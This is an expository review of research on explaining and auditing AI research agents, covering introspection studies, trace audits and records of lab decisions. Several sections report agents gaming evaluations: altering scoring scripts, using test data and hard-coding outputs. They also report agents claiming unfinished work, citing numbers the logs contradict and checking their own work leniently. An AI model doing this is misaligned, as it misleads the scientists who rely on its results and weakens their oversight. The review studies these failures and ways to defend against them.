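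One score measured how well a feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the baseline's 98.92. At that score, a random text about the concept would activate Kimi K3's feature more than a random control text would about 96% of the time. Another score measured how much steering with the feature made Gemma write about the concept. The best agent on this measure, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, while the baseline scored 57.75. These scores correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on the judge's scale of 0 to 4.

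The agents could design good experiments and then misread them. Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected a supposed "cat" feature after finding that it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. When looking for a Portuguese feature, however, it wrote matching texts in several languages and then submitted a feature that was more active on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese.

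The benchmark covers one model, allows one feature per concept, and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to judge the steering. Tan and colleagues also tuned the steering strength for the agents' features but kept the baseline's fixed, so the two may not be perfectly comparable. The gap is still large enough to matter to a laboratory that asks one agent to explain another. The explaining agent could well find a feature that detects the head's preference, but that feature may have no effect on the choice of assay.

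### Can a model detect its own activity?

Asking the agent about its own activity would take much less work than searching for features, if its answers were accurate. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers are accurate at Anthropic using concept injection, in which the experimenter plants a concept and so knows the right answer. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

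When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. He also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often.

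These rates would make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose an email influences 50 of an agent's 100 choices, and the agent reports the influence in 20% of those cases and never reports one falsely. It will say yes 10 times, always correctly, and no 90 times, 40 of them wrongly. A real agent could do better or worse, since an injection is an artificial signal that models never encounter in training. The prompt matters too. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

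In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said no. If he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, it was more likely to say yes, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal activity. An agent that explains why it excluded a measurement could likewise be right that it meant to do so but wrong about why.

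### Inside knowledge or a good guess

A model can also describe itself correctly by guessing, as an informed outsider would. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which looks like inside knowledge. Lindsey describes a simpler explanation from Song and colleagues, which is that models are good at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. This fits the finding of Mayne and colleagues that explanations from other model families were almost as useful as a model's own.

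A fairer test uses reasons that an outsider couldn't guess. In another study that Lindsey describes, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training on such reports made them more accurate. If an assay agent had learned to count speed three times as much as cost, it couldn't guess that ratio from common sense. But the training might also have given the models a separate description of their preferences, which they could repeat without access to the calculation behind a particular choice.

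In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability tools to describe what their own features represent and which parts of the input influenced an answer. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it. Song's objection about similarity may apply here too, and a model trained this way can learn the tools' mistakes.

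A model's correct report of an injected concept is harder to dismiss as a good guess, because an outsider could not tell from the text which concept Lindsey had planted. Concept injection therefore shows that some models have some access to their own activity, but much more evidence would be needed to show that an agent knows why it picked an assay.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, *t*′, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

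J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,*t*′ / ∂h_ℓ,*t*

Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what the model could write about in general, not just what it is about to output in one prompt.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high on the list before the model answered. After they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. This is a form of patching that exchanges a single concept and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Across many categories, these swaps moved the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

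They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens directions capture and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, while swapping the rest succeeded 5% of the time. When they also stopped the rest from affecting the captured part in later layers, its success rate fell to zero. So a model's reports about its own thoughts seem to depend on a small part of its activity.

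That part includes some work the model doesn't write out. When it was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared on the list but not in its output. A self-report that draws on such activity could be faithful even if the output doesn't show the working.

But a model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. In one test, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective, and the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. Anthropic also says that most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the reportable part. If the head's email influenced the choice of assay through the rest of the network, the agent might be unable to report that influence, even if it answered honestly.

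The lens is an approximation. It mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. The main results come from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### From one choice to a whole campaign

A laboratory that rents a closed commercial model can't use most of these tools because it can't record or change the model's activations. It could study an open-weight model instead, but the explanation would apply to its own agent only if that agent ran on the same model.

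Research decisions also depend on a long history. Suppose an agent excludes a reading because of a note it wrote 900 steps earlier. An attribution graph for the exclusion would lead back to the note, but explaining why the agent wrote the note would require another graph. If a different agent wrote it, as could happen in the beamline team, the second graph might be of a different model. Errors also accumulate. If each graph accounted for 85% of the influence and the shares multiplied, a chain of five would account for only 44%.

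The work also grows quickly with the length of a run. A run of 2,000 steps with 300 tokens each contains 600,000 tokens, and a graph explains the choice of just one of them. A researcher who tries patching every place in a model with 60 layers and a history of 10,000 tokens has 600,000 places to try. With 5,000 numbers per layer at two bytes each, storing the activations for the whole run would take about 360 gigabytes. If she keeps the exact text and the same model, she can recreate the activations by running the text through the model again instead of storing them.

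It is more practical to search a run with a quick method and examine only a few steps closely. The Jacobian lens suits the search because it needs only a few matrix multiplications at each place. Gurnee and colleagues used it in safety evaluations, where words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared on its list even when the output didn't mention them. A laboratory with an open model could look for words about authority or hoped-for results near its agent's important decisions, then use patching on the few steps where they appear. This search would miss any influence that never reached the list, so the laboratory should still test the most important decisions by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

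## What have audits of agents' research traces found?

A laboratory that can't inspect its agent's internal workings can still read the trace and check whether the recorded steps support the conclusion. The auditor takes the written reasoning at face value, as a referee does with a paper. A conclusion lacks support if the trace contains no experiment behind a reported number, or contains a result that contradicts the conclusion. This is true even though the written reasoning may have had little influence on the agent's choices, as the tests of stated reasons showed.

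### Turning traces into graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two scaffolds. In four domains, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation or a scan with an atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL was built for), the ions in a solution, or the layout of a network of resistors. The eighth domain, planning the synthesis of a molecule, fell in between.

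The agents did well on procedures when the task description guided them, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest molecule and ion tasks. In a statistical analysis of what predicted success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

To study the reasoning itself, the team sampled traces from one scaffold, ReAct, in which the model writes its thoughts and tool calls as one stream of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted, and supported each arrow with a quotation. The team then searched the resulting graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

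| Pattern | Meaning | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | The agent revises no hypothesis | 71% |
| Evidence ignored | The agent gathers a result and never uses it | 68% |
| Untested claim | The agent states a hypothesis and runs no test of it | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | A result leads the agent to replace its hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent tests | Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

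One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, but guessed without consulting it. Another proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms near 1.46 on the spectrum's scale, but the measured signal, at 1.43, came from only three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway.

### How much evidence did the agents ignore?

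The figure of 68% is easy to misread, because it counts traces and not pieces of evidence. Suppose an agent gathers 22 results in a run and uses each one with a probability of 95%. The chance that it leaves at least one unused is

1 − 0.95^22 ≈ 0.68

So an agent that uses nearly all its evidence could still produce this figure. A chemist's notebook would probably also contain a few readings that she never mentions again. Ríos-García and colleagues labelled only agents' traces, so we can't tell how much worse the agents are than people.

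The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the labelling model. If the agent used all 22 results but Claude missed 5% of the arrows, about 68% of the traces would appear to ignore evidence. Human experts agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 traces. That is good for single labels, but less reassuring here because one missing arrow can make a trace appear to ignore evidence. Claude was also instructed to leave out an arrow when it was uncertain. It labelled each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed results that an agent used much later.

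Another instruction required Claude to label every reply from a tool as evidence, even a routine confirmation that a file had been copied. An agent has no reason to use such a confirmation, which may partly explain why the rate of ignored evidence was highest (82%) in domains that mostly involve procedures and lowest (60%) in those where the agent had to find something hidden.

The paper's figures also conflict with each other. Its appendix puts ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and refutation-driven revision at only 4% and 1%, respectively. These revision rates fit the 26% figure only if the third model's rate was much higher, or if the two sets of figures come from different traces or definitions. The equal rates of ignored evidence give no sign that Claude judged its own traces more leniently.

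An agent may also change its mind without writing anything down. If it suspects silver, sees no precipitate and moves on to a test for copper, it has in effect dropped silver, but the graph contains no update. An auditor could catch some of these cases by checking what the agent did next as well as what it wrote. The low rates of revision are therefore best read as rates of *written* revision. They are still a problem for anyone checking the work, because the trace doesn't show why the agent ruled out silver.

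### Giving agents a head start

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They took part of an earlier run, placed it in the agent's history as if the agent had just done it, and let the agent continue. This part came from either a successful or a failed run, and covered either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software reran every tool call in it, so the agent continued from a real state of the experiment.

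On tasks with a known procedure, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate above normal. On the molecule and ion tasks, early steps barely helped, and the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. By then the hard part was probably over, so the improvement doesn't show that they had learned to reason better. Giving them nearly complete failed runs cut success on these tasks to 12% or less. The team interprets this as a sign that bad reasoning anchors the agent. That is plausible, but the ion task provides only a limited amount of sample, and repeating a failed run may also have used up material the agent needed.

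The team then calculated the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* repeated attempts at a task. If it solves the task with probability *p* each time, this chance is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 6% chance of four successes in a row and a 3% chance of five. On the molecule and ion tasks, the measured chance fell below 5% after four to six attempts.

This steep fall shows that the same agent often solved a task on one run and failed on the next. If it had solved the same half of the tasks on every run, the figure would have stayed at 50%. But the team drew the borrowed runs from tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, which excluded tasks that an agent always solved, so some fall was inevitable. The result is still a good reason for laboratories not to rely on a single run.

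### Can the process justify the result?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it" until developers train models on reasoning itself.

A reliabilist would object that a process can justify its results by being right nearly every time, even if its steps look careless. The study's data support this objection. Agents scored almost perfectly on some guided procedures, yet those were the domains where they ignored evidence most often. Ignoring evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's answer is right, at least across domains.

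The conclusion is much more convincing for the unknown molecules and ions, because the agents failed on them often and unpredictably. They therefore had no reliable track record, and an untested hypothesis in the trace can't make up for that. A chemist should treat such an answer as a suggestion and test it with another measurement.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Studies from 2026 have audited some of the newer models but used different methods, so their figures can't directly show whether the patterns in the graphs have become rarer.

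### What the finished paper hides

Some research systems hand over only a finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which take a broad research direction and return a paper on machine learning. They designed experiments to look for four failures, and found evidence of all of them:

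- inappropriate benchmark selection, in which the system chooses test datasets that make high scores easy and avoids harder or more representative ones
- data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training
- metric misuse, in which the system chooses a measure of success that doesn't suit the question
- post hoc selection bias, in which it runs several versions and chooses which to report after seeing the results

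In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on this work, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes the second failure as the systems peeking at test data. The failures don't require an intention to cheat, and Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah trace them largely to subtle design choices and unchecked assumptions.

Someone who reads only the paper has little chance of catching most of these failures. Suppose a system trains ten versions of a model, scores each on the test data and writes up the best. The paper describes one model and its real score, but the code shows a loop over ten versions and the log shows the nine other scores. According to Luthra and colleagues, auditing was substantially more effective with full traces and code than with the final manuscripts alone. Traces and code probably help least with a badly chosen metric, which an expert can often spot in the paper.

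### Numbers that do not match the logs

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited newer agents on unsolved problems. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, helped set 15 projects that followed up on published or forthcoming papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each project and submitted a paper with its code and logs. The instructions stated every condition in advance, including that each number in the paper had to be traceable to a log entry.

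None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for integrity. In 90 of them the paper and the code didn't match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. Many had more than one of these faults. Only three agents ever passed the check: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. A single fault anywhere in a submission was enough to fail it, but the other six agents would have failed every time even if passing had required only 90% of the items.

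Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces themselves to see how things had gone wrong. In 58 they found lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent accepted a weak check as proof that it had finished or that its results were sound. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but wrote a launch script that covered only one. It then based its completion check on the script's list of runs instead of the plan. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent relied on this check in every later review.

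In 34 traces, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of going back to try to fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three new materials, and wrote its paper about that result. Lee and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure to do what the scientist asked. It is much less serious than the missing runs, because a reader who learns that a method failed has not been misled.

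The study's main weakness is that GPT-6 Astra, which graded every submission four times, was also the agent with the best score. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions with a model from a different company. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so Astra's lead probably isn't due only to bias in its own grading. However, the second judge passed twice as many of the 30 submissions as Astra did. Even if the number of passes doubled across all 135 submissions, more than two thirds would still fail.

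To find out where the unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each one in the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and invented numbers were less common. For instance, an agent might report an accuracy of 0.91 for its new method when the log gives that figure for an earlier version.

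An auditor therefore needs to check more than whether a number appears in the files. A search for 0.91 would find it, and a check of this kind accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the text around a number with the labels on each possible source, and tests whether the match is better than it would be for made-up numbers close by. The program certified about a quarter of the claims it examined. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified claims, but most of the uncertified claims were traceable too. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a claim is traceable, but a person still has to check the claims without one.

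### Agents that score their own work

An agent has more opportunity to mislead when it also calculates its own score. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, began with a pilot study in which agents tried to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. The agents received the original code and data, including the test data, and reported their own results. In 5 of 12 tasks, they gamed the evaluation in at least one of four ways:

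- They scored the model on a favourable part of the test set and reported that as the main result.
- They used information from the test set to choose or tune the model.
- They changed the scoring script, or declared the official metric wrong and invented another.
- They wrote the final outputs directly into the code, or copied predictions from earlier runs.

Zhong and colleagues point out that much scientific code comes without a clear metric or a fixed split between training and test data. An agent that chooses its own split may be doing so only because none was provided, but that doesn't excuse writing the answers into the code.

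For the main study, the team repaired the code for 20 benchmarks, fixed the data splits and hid the test data. One agent improved the model, another scored it on the hidden data, and a third read the whole trace for signs of gaming. The auditors flagged no runs. To check whether the auditors had been too lax, the team had three different agents audit half of the runs again and gave auditors the known cases of cheating from the pilot. The auditors caught all of the known cases.

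The clean record shows that the arrangement works, but the agents may not have become more honest, because some of the four methods were impossible once they could no longer reach the test data. Zhong and colleagues also repaired the code when they separated the roles, so we can't tell which change helped more. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study had clear rules too, and most still submitted unsupported numbers. This suggests that rules alone aren't enough when an agent reports its own results, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

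The traces also helped interpret legitimate gains. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error on a power-grid problem by 64%, the largest improvement in the study. The trace shows it did this mainly by adding a version of the scoring metric to the training objective and adjusting the training settings. Nearly all the gains came from familiar engineering of this kind. A scientist who saw only the 64% figure might have thought the agent had discovered something about power grids.

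### Scoring the experiments apart from the model

All these audits depend on someone's reading of text or code. In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) instead judge an agent's decisions from a record of the experiments it ordered, so they don't have to interpret its reasoning. The agent orders experiments in batches from a simulated laboratory, which returns measurements and records each order in a ledger that the agent can't alter. The benchmark has six campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. Five use measurements from published experiments, and the sixth uses a model of the data from the propylene catalyst search in which chemists edited the curves. The agent can test at most 11% of the candidates, and at the end it must submit a model that predicts how untested candidates will perform.

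An agent must pass two separate gates to succeed. The discovery gate evaluates only the experiments the agent chose, usually by how many good candidates they included. The learning gate evaluates only the final model, by how well it ranks candidates that the agent was never able to test. The ranking score divides the value of each candidate near the top of the list by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position, so that earlier places count for more. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the best possible total. If three candidates have values of 3, 2 and 0, the right order gives 3 + 2/1.58 ≈ 4.26. A model that puts the zero-value candidate first, followed by the other two in the right order, gets 3/1.58 + 2/2 ≈ 2.89, or 68% of the maximum.

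In a campaign to find a selective biosensor, a rule that ignores all its measurements and picks variants from a pattern in the catalogue finds enough good ones to pass the discovery gate, but its model fails the learning gate. Passing the discovery gate alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent learned anything from its experiments.

Wen and Liu ran ten agents three times on each campaign, and 51 of the 180 attempts passed both the discovery gate and the learning gate. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 13 successes out of 18, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 12. Of the 129 failures, 29 failed only the discovery gate, 34 only the learning gate and 66 both. Small differences between agents mean very little with three attempts per campaign. Some models may also have memorized the published data. Wen and Liu blocked known sources of the answers during the runs but couldn't remove them from the models'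 training data.

The ledger can also show what kind of mistake an agent made. In a campaign to improve an enzyme, Claude Sonnet 5.5 submitted one of the best rankings of any agent and found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required. But most were near-copies of each other. They came from only 142 distinct families, short of the required 175, so the agent had used much of its budget confirming what it already knew. In the biosensor campaign, the failed attempts found good variants too late. About 70% of the first batch were good variants in successful attempts, while the failed attempts reached that rate only in the third and last batch, when too few orders remained to find the 21 they needed.

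## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision later?

A ledger of orders, like the one in Wen and Liu's simulated laboratory, records which experiments an agent ran and when. That is enough to judge whether the agent chose well, but explaining why it ran a particular experiment also requires knowing what else it could have run, what information it had then and who let it go ahead. Laboratories rarely keep this information, and it is very hard to recover afterwards.

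### Records of actions and records of decisions

Most tools for recording research track execution. Luthra and colleagues cite PROV, a general model for describing where data came from, and AiiDA, which records how calculations depend on one another. A colleague reading the execution record of a beamline measurement could learn that the motors moved to a certain position, the detector counted for ten seconds and a particular program turned the image into a number. She could use the record to repeat every step, but not to find out why anyone measured that spot.

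She could find this in the record called decision provenance. The example below, with invented details, returns to the optimiser that had to choose between spot A, close to some good readings, and spot B, in an unvisited area.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Measure spot A next (reading 47, 14:32) |
| Goal | Find the strongest signal on the wafer |
| Options considered | A, score 0.85; B, score 0.80; 398 other spots with lower scores |
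| Evidence available then | Readings 1 to 46, in a saved copy; readings 31 and 32 are the closest to A |
| Expected result | 0.80, with an uncertainty of 0.05 |
| Chooser | Bayesian optimiser, upper confidence bound with κ = 1 |
| Approver | The scientist on shift approved κ and the scan area at 09:10; nobody approved this measurement individually |
| Model and software | Version of the optimiser, its kernel and its random seed |
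| Result | 0.61 |
| Later reversals | Next day: beam misaligned for readings 31 and 32, both withdrawn; without them, A scores 0.75 and B 0.80 |

The result was almost four standard errors below the prediction, which is a good reason to look for a fault. The evidence field points to readings 31 and 32. The list of options shows that the fault changed the decision, because the optimiser would otherwise have measured B.

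The record has to preserve the evidence as it was when the decision was made. If the laboratory overwrote the two bad readings with corrected ones, a colleague who recalculated the scores would find B ahead and might conclude that the optimiser had malfunctioned. The software version also has to be recorded, because a different version could produce a different result. This is especially important with a commercial language model, which its provider may replace within months.

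An optimiser can fill in most of these fields automatically. A language-model agent is harder to record because it has no list of scored options unless the scaffold prompts it to write one. That list is a self-report and may include options that never had any chance of being chosen. If the provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the full reasoning can't be recorded.

### What an old archive leaves out

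In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tested how much people can reconstruct without such records. They analysed 118,298 records that an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip, had saved between 2023 and 2026. The files contained times, positions and settings, but nobody had designed them to explain decisions.

The team learned a lot from the archive about what people did. They divided it into 1,223 sessions and found regular habits. For example, when operators moved to a new place on the sample, the next measurement was a spectrum 90% of the time and an image 5% of the time.

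Kalinin and colleagues could not recover the operators' reasons from the archive. In sessions that people seem to have run by hand, retries, in which the operator takes the same image again with different settings, took up 31.8% of the measurement time, more than any other step. The archive contains both images and the changed settings, but not what was wrong with the first image or why the operator expected the new settings to help. Kalinin and colleagues interpret every retry as a judgement about quality. But a planned comparison of two settings would leave the same pair of files, and regular switching between settings accounts for nearly half of the changes they detected across the archive.

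The files also don't show whether a person, a script or an agent was in control. The team had to guess from the timing, because machines tend to work at regular intervals. About 80% of the records don't identify the material. The laboratory usually studied one material for weeks at a time, so an apparent gradual change in how people used the microscope may only be a change of sample.

Kalinin and colleagues deliberately used only the instrument's files. Notebooks, emails and the operators themselves could probably supply some of the missing reasons, although people aren't always right about why they did something, especially three years later. The study therefore makes a strong case for recording decisions as they happen.

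For decisions by AI systems, Kalinin and colleagues propose recording the goal, the evidence, the objective, the candidate actions and their expected value or uncertainty, the chosen action, the delay, any human override and the outcome. They also want laboratories to keep failed attempts and actions that a safety check blocked, which ordinary archives leave out.

They require much less of people, who would explain why they chose a region or stopped an experiment but not why they turned each knob. This is sensible because one decision often covers a lot of routine work. In one session, 671 events amounted to 215 repetitions of the same cycle under an unchanged policy, so one explanation of the policy would cover them all.

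### An audit of three beamline sessions

Agents that collaborate by exchanging messages leave a much fuller record than a microscope. Luthra and colleagues kept every message from their three beamline sessions and used them to trace who had contributed what.

One scientist directed the team. An agent called Team Lead turned the scientist's aims into tasks for the operating, analysis and steering agents, and for a fourth agent that produced live plots and reports. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The main sample was a film of tiny rods that stood upright in a hexagonal pattern in some places and lay flat in layers in others.

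| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Find where the signal from upright rods is strongest | Find a distinct region and its boundary | Map the orientation of both arrangements |
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Decisions that drew on another participant's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Error corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections involving two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |

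Nobody could trace this many decisions by hand, so an automated pipeline based on Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work after the sessions:

1. It labelled the purpose of each message twice, with differently worded prompts and without the sender's name.
2. It extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in two separate passes. If only one pass found an item, two out of three further checks had to confirm it.
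3. It linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, and each correction to the original error and the fix. Every link again needed two votes out of three.
4. It followed ideas forward to see whether the team adopted, postponed or rejected them, and whether anyone later reversed the decision.
5. It matched decisions to the edits in the code that carried them out, and those edits to the results they produced.

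The finished chains run from an idea through a decision and a code change to a result. For example, in the second session the scientist noticed what looked like an extra peak in measurement 460. Team Lead agreed and asked the analysis agent to find it. The agent's first script missed the peak. The agent then examined a plot of neighbouring measurements, found roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it precisely. The team later used that peak to steer measurements. An execution record would contain the second script, but not that it was written because a person had looked at a plot.

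The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text and proposed about a fifth of the ideas, but made 31–38% of the decisions. Disclosing only the share of text written by AI would greatly understate the scientist's role.

The corrections show why settings alone are a poor record. In the third session, Team Lead confirmed that the minimum step between measurements was 0.01 mm. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the steering agent found and corrected the fault in the code. A log of the settings would have accurately listed the 0.01 mm minimum step, but anyone who relied on it would have been wrong about where the measurements were taken.

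### How far to trust the audit

The labels for ideas, decisions and links came from a language model, so Luthra and colleagues compared them with labels from two people and two OpenAI models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

On 60 messages, including 17 chosen because they were hard to label, the pipeline's kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.48 with the other. The two people agreed with each other about equally well, at 0.47. The OpenAI models agreed with the pipeline more closely, at 0.68 and 0.71. The models may share an interpretation of the definitions that people don't, so agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

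The chains matter more than the labels. One human annotator accepted 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 decision chains, while each OpenAI model accepted 12 of the same 13. A chain failed if any link was wrong, including who got the credit, so a decision whose chain was rejected may still have owed something to others. The human check may not be fully independent, because the annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

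When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, 58–70% of corrections still involved several participants, but the share of decisions that drew on others fell to 37–46%. The finding about corrections is fairly solid. The estimate that about half of decisions drew on others is rougher, and it comes from one scientist working with one set of agents at one beamline.

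Even with better labels, a link shows only that a decision came after an idea and used it. The team might have made the same decision anyway. Without the scientist's remark about measurement 460, the analysis agent might have found the extra peak ten minutes later. The log also contains only what the participants wrote, and Luthra and colleagues point out that they inferred self-corrections from visible events, not from internal reasoning.

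To test whether a message caused a decision, a researcher could restore the agent's history up to the decision, delete the message and run the agent several times, as with running the assay agent without the email from the head of the laboratory. The log can't replace this test, but it preserves the history that the test requires. The researcher can't rerun the scientist in this way, so the causes of human decisions will remain less certain.

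### Predictions written in advance

The expected result is the easiest field to make up afterwards, because almost any result can seem predictable once it is known. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that writes algorithms to find short patterns in DNA where proteins bind. Before writing any code, the agent must save a hypothesis and a numerical range for the score it expects. After the test, it must compare the result with its prediction.

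Simply telling the agent to follow the scientific method didn't work. It skipped predictions or wrote the hypothesis after the fact, so Smith made it produce a file at every step.

Smith then removed parts of this procedure in a preregistered experiment, with ten runs for each version, and found no sign that making predictions led to better algorithms. Each algorithm's score is the probability that it ranks a real binding sequence above a control sequence. After 15 rounds, the average score was 0.79 for the full procedure, 0.84 for the version without predictions, and 0.89 for a minimal prompt with little more than the problem and the last attempt. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, so the full procedure and the version without predictions may perform equally well. On a separate set of genomic data, the best algorithms from the full procedure and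 the minimal prompt scored almost the same.

The predictions weren't very accurate either. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of the results fell inside the predicted range, and the agents' predictions didn't improve as a run went on. In four of the five versions that made predictions, most of the results outside the range fell below it.

Smith calls the parts of the procedure "essentially theater" in terms of score, but a higher score isn't the main reason to keep a record. The saved predictions showed that these agents were usually too optimistic, which a laboratory would want to know before giving them expensive instrument time. They also prevent an agent from claiming afterward that it expected a surprising result. They don't show that the stated hypothesis was the reason for a change, since an agent could choose the change first and then write a hypothesis to fit it.

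The full procedure used seven to eight times as many tokens as 15 fresh attempts, mostly because the agent reread earlier material. All the text it wrote made up only about 4% of the tokens. A laboratory could therefore ask for a short prediction before each experiment without adopting the rest of the procedure.

### Going back to an earlier state

A record is more useful if people can return to the state it describes. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist chooses or edits the hypothesis for each round, and agents then carry out the analyses. The system saves every request, its result and a snapshot of any code.

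Separate audit agents can read these checkpoints and answer the scientist's questions, such as why the system ran an analysis or what evidence supports a claim. In one project, this auditing revealed that the research agents had gained access to test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues found the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, fixed the security gap and repeated the affected work. They might never have noticed the problem from a final report alone, and if they had kept only a text log, they would have had to rebuild the earlier state themselves.

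In a test with planted errors, an audit agent scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. People with an audit agent found far more of the planted errors than people who had only the paper and code. But real errors may be less obvious than planted ones. An audit agent's explanation of why an analysis was run is another model's interpretation of the record, so the scientist should ask which entries support it and read them.

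### Who was allowed to decide?

The approver field needs as much care as the scientific fields. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent limited authority over an instrument that separates and weighs the molecules in a sample. The agent helped find which of 28 reaction mixtures produced the most of an organic dye. Before the agent could start the campaign, a researcher had to approve the objective, the method, the permitted samples and a maximum of 20 injections, and then separately switch on the agent's access to the instrument.

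These limits worked as intended at first. The software blocked an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had switched on access. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

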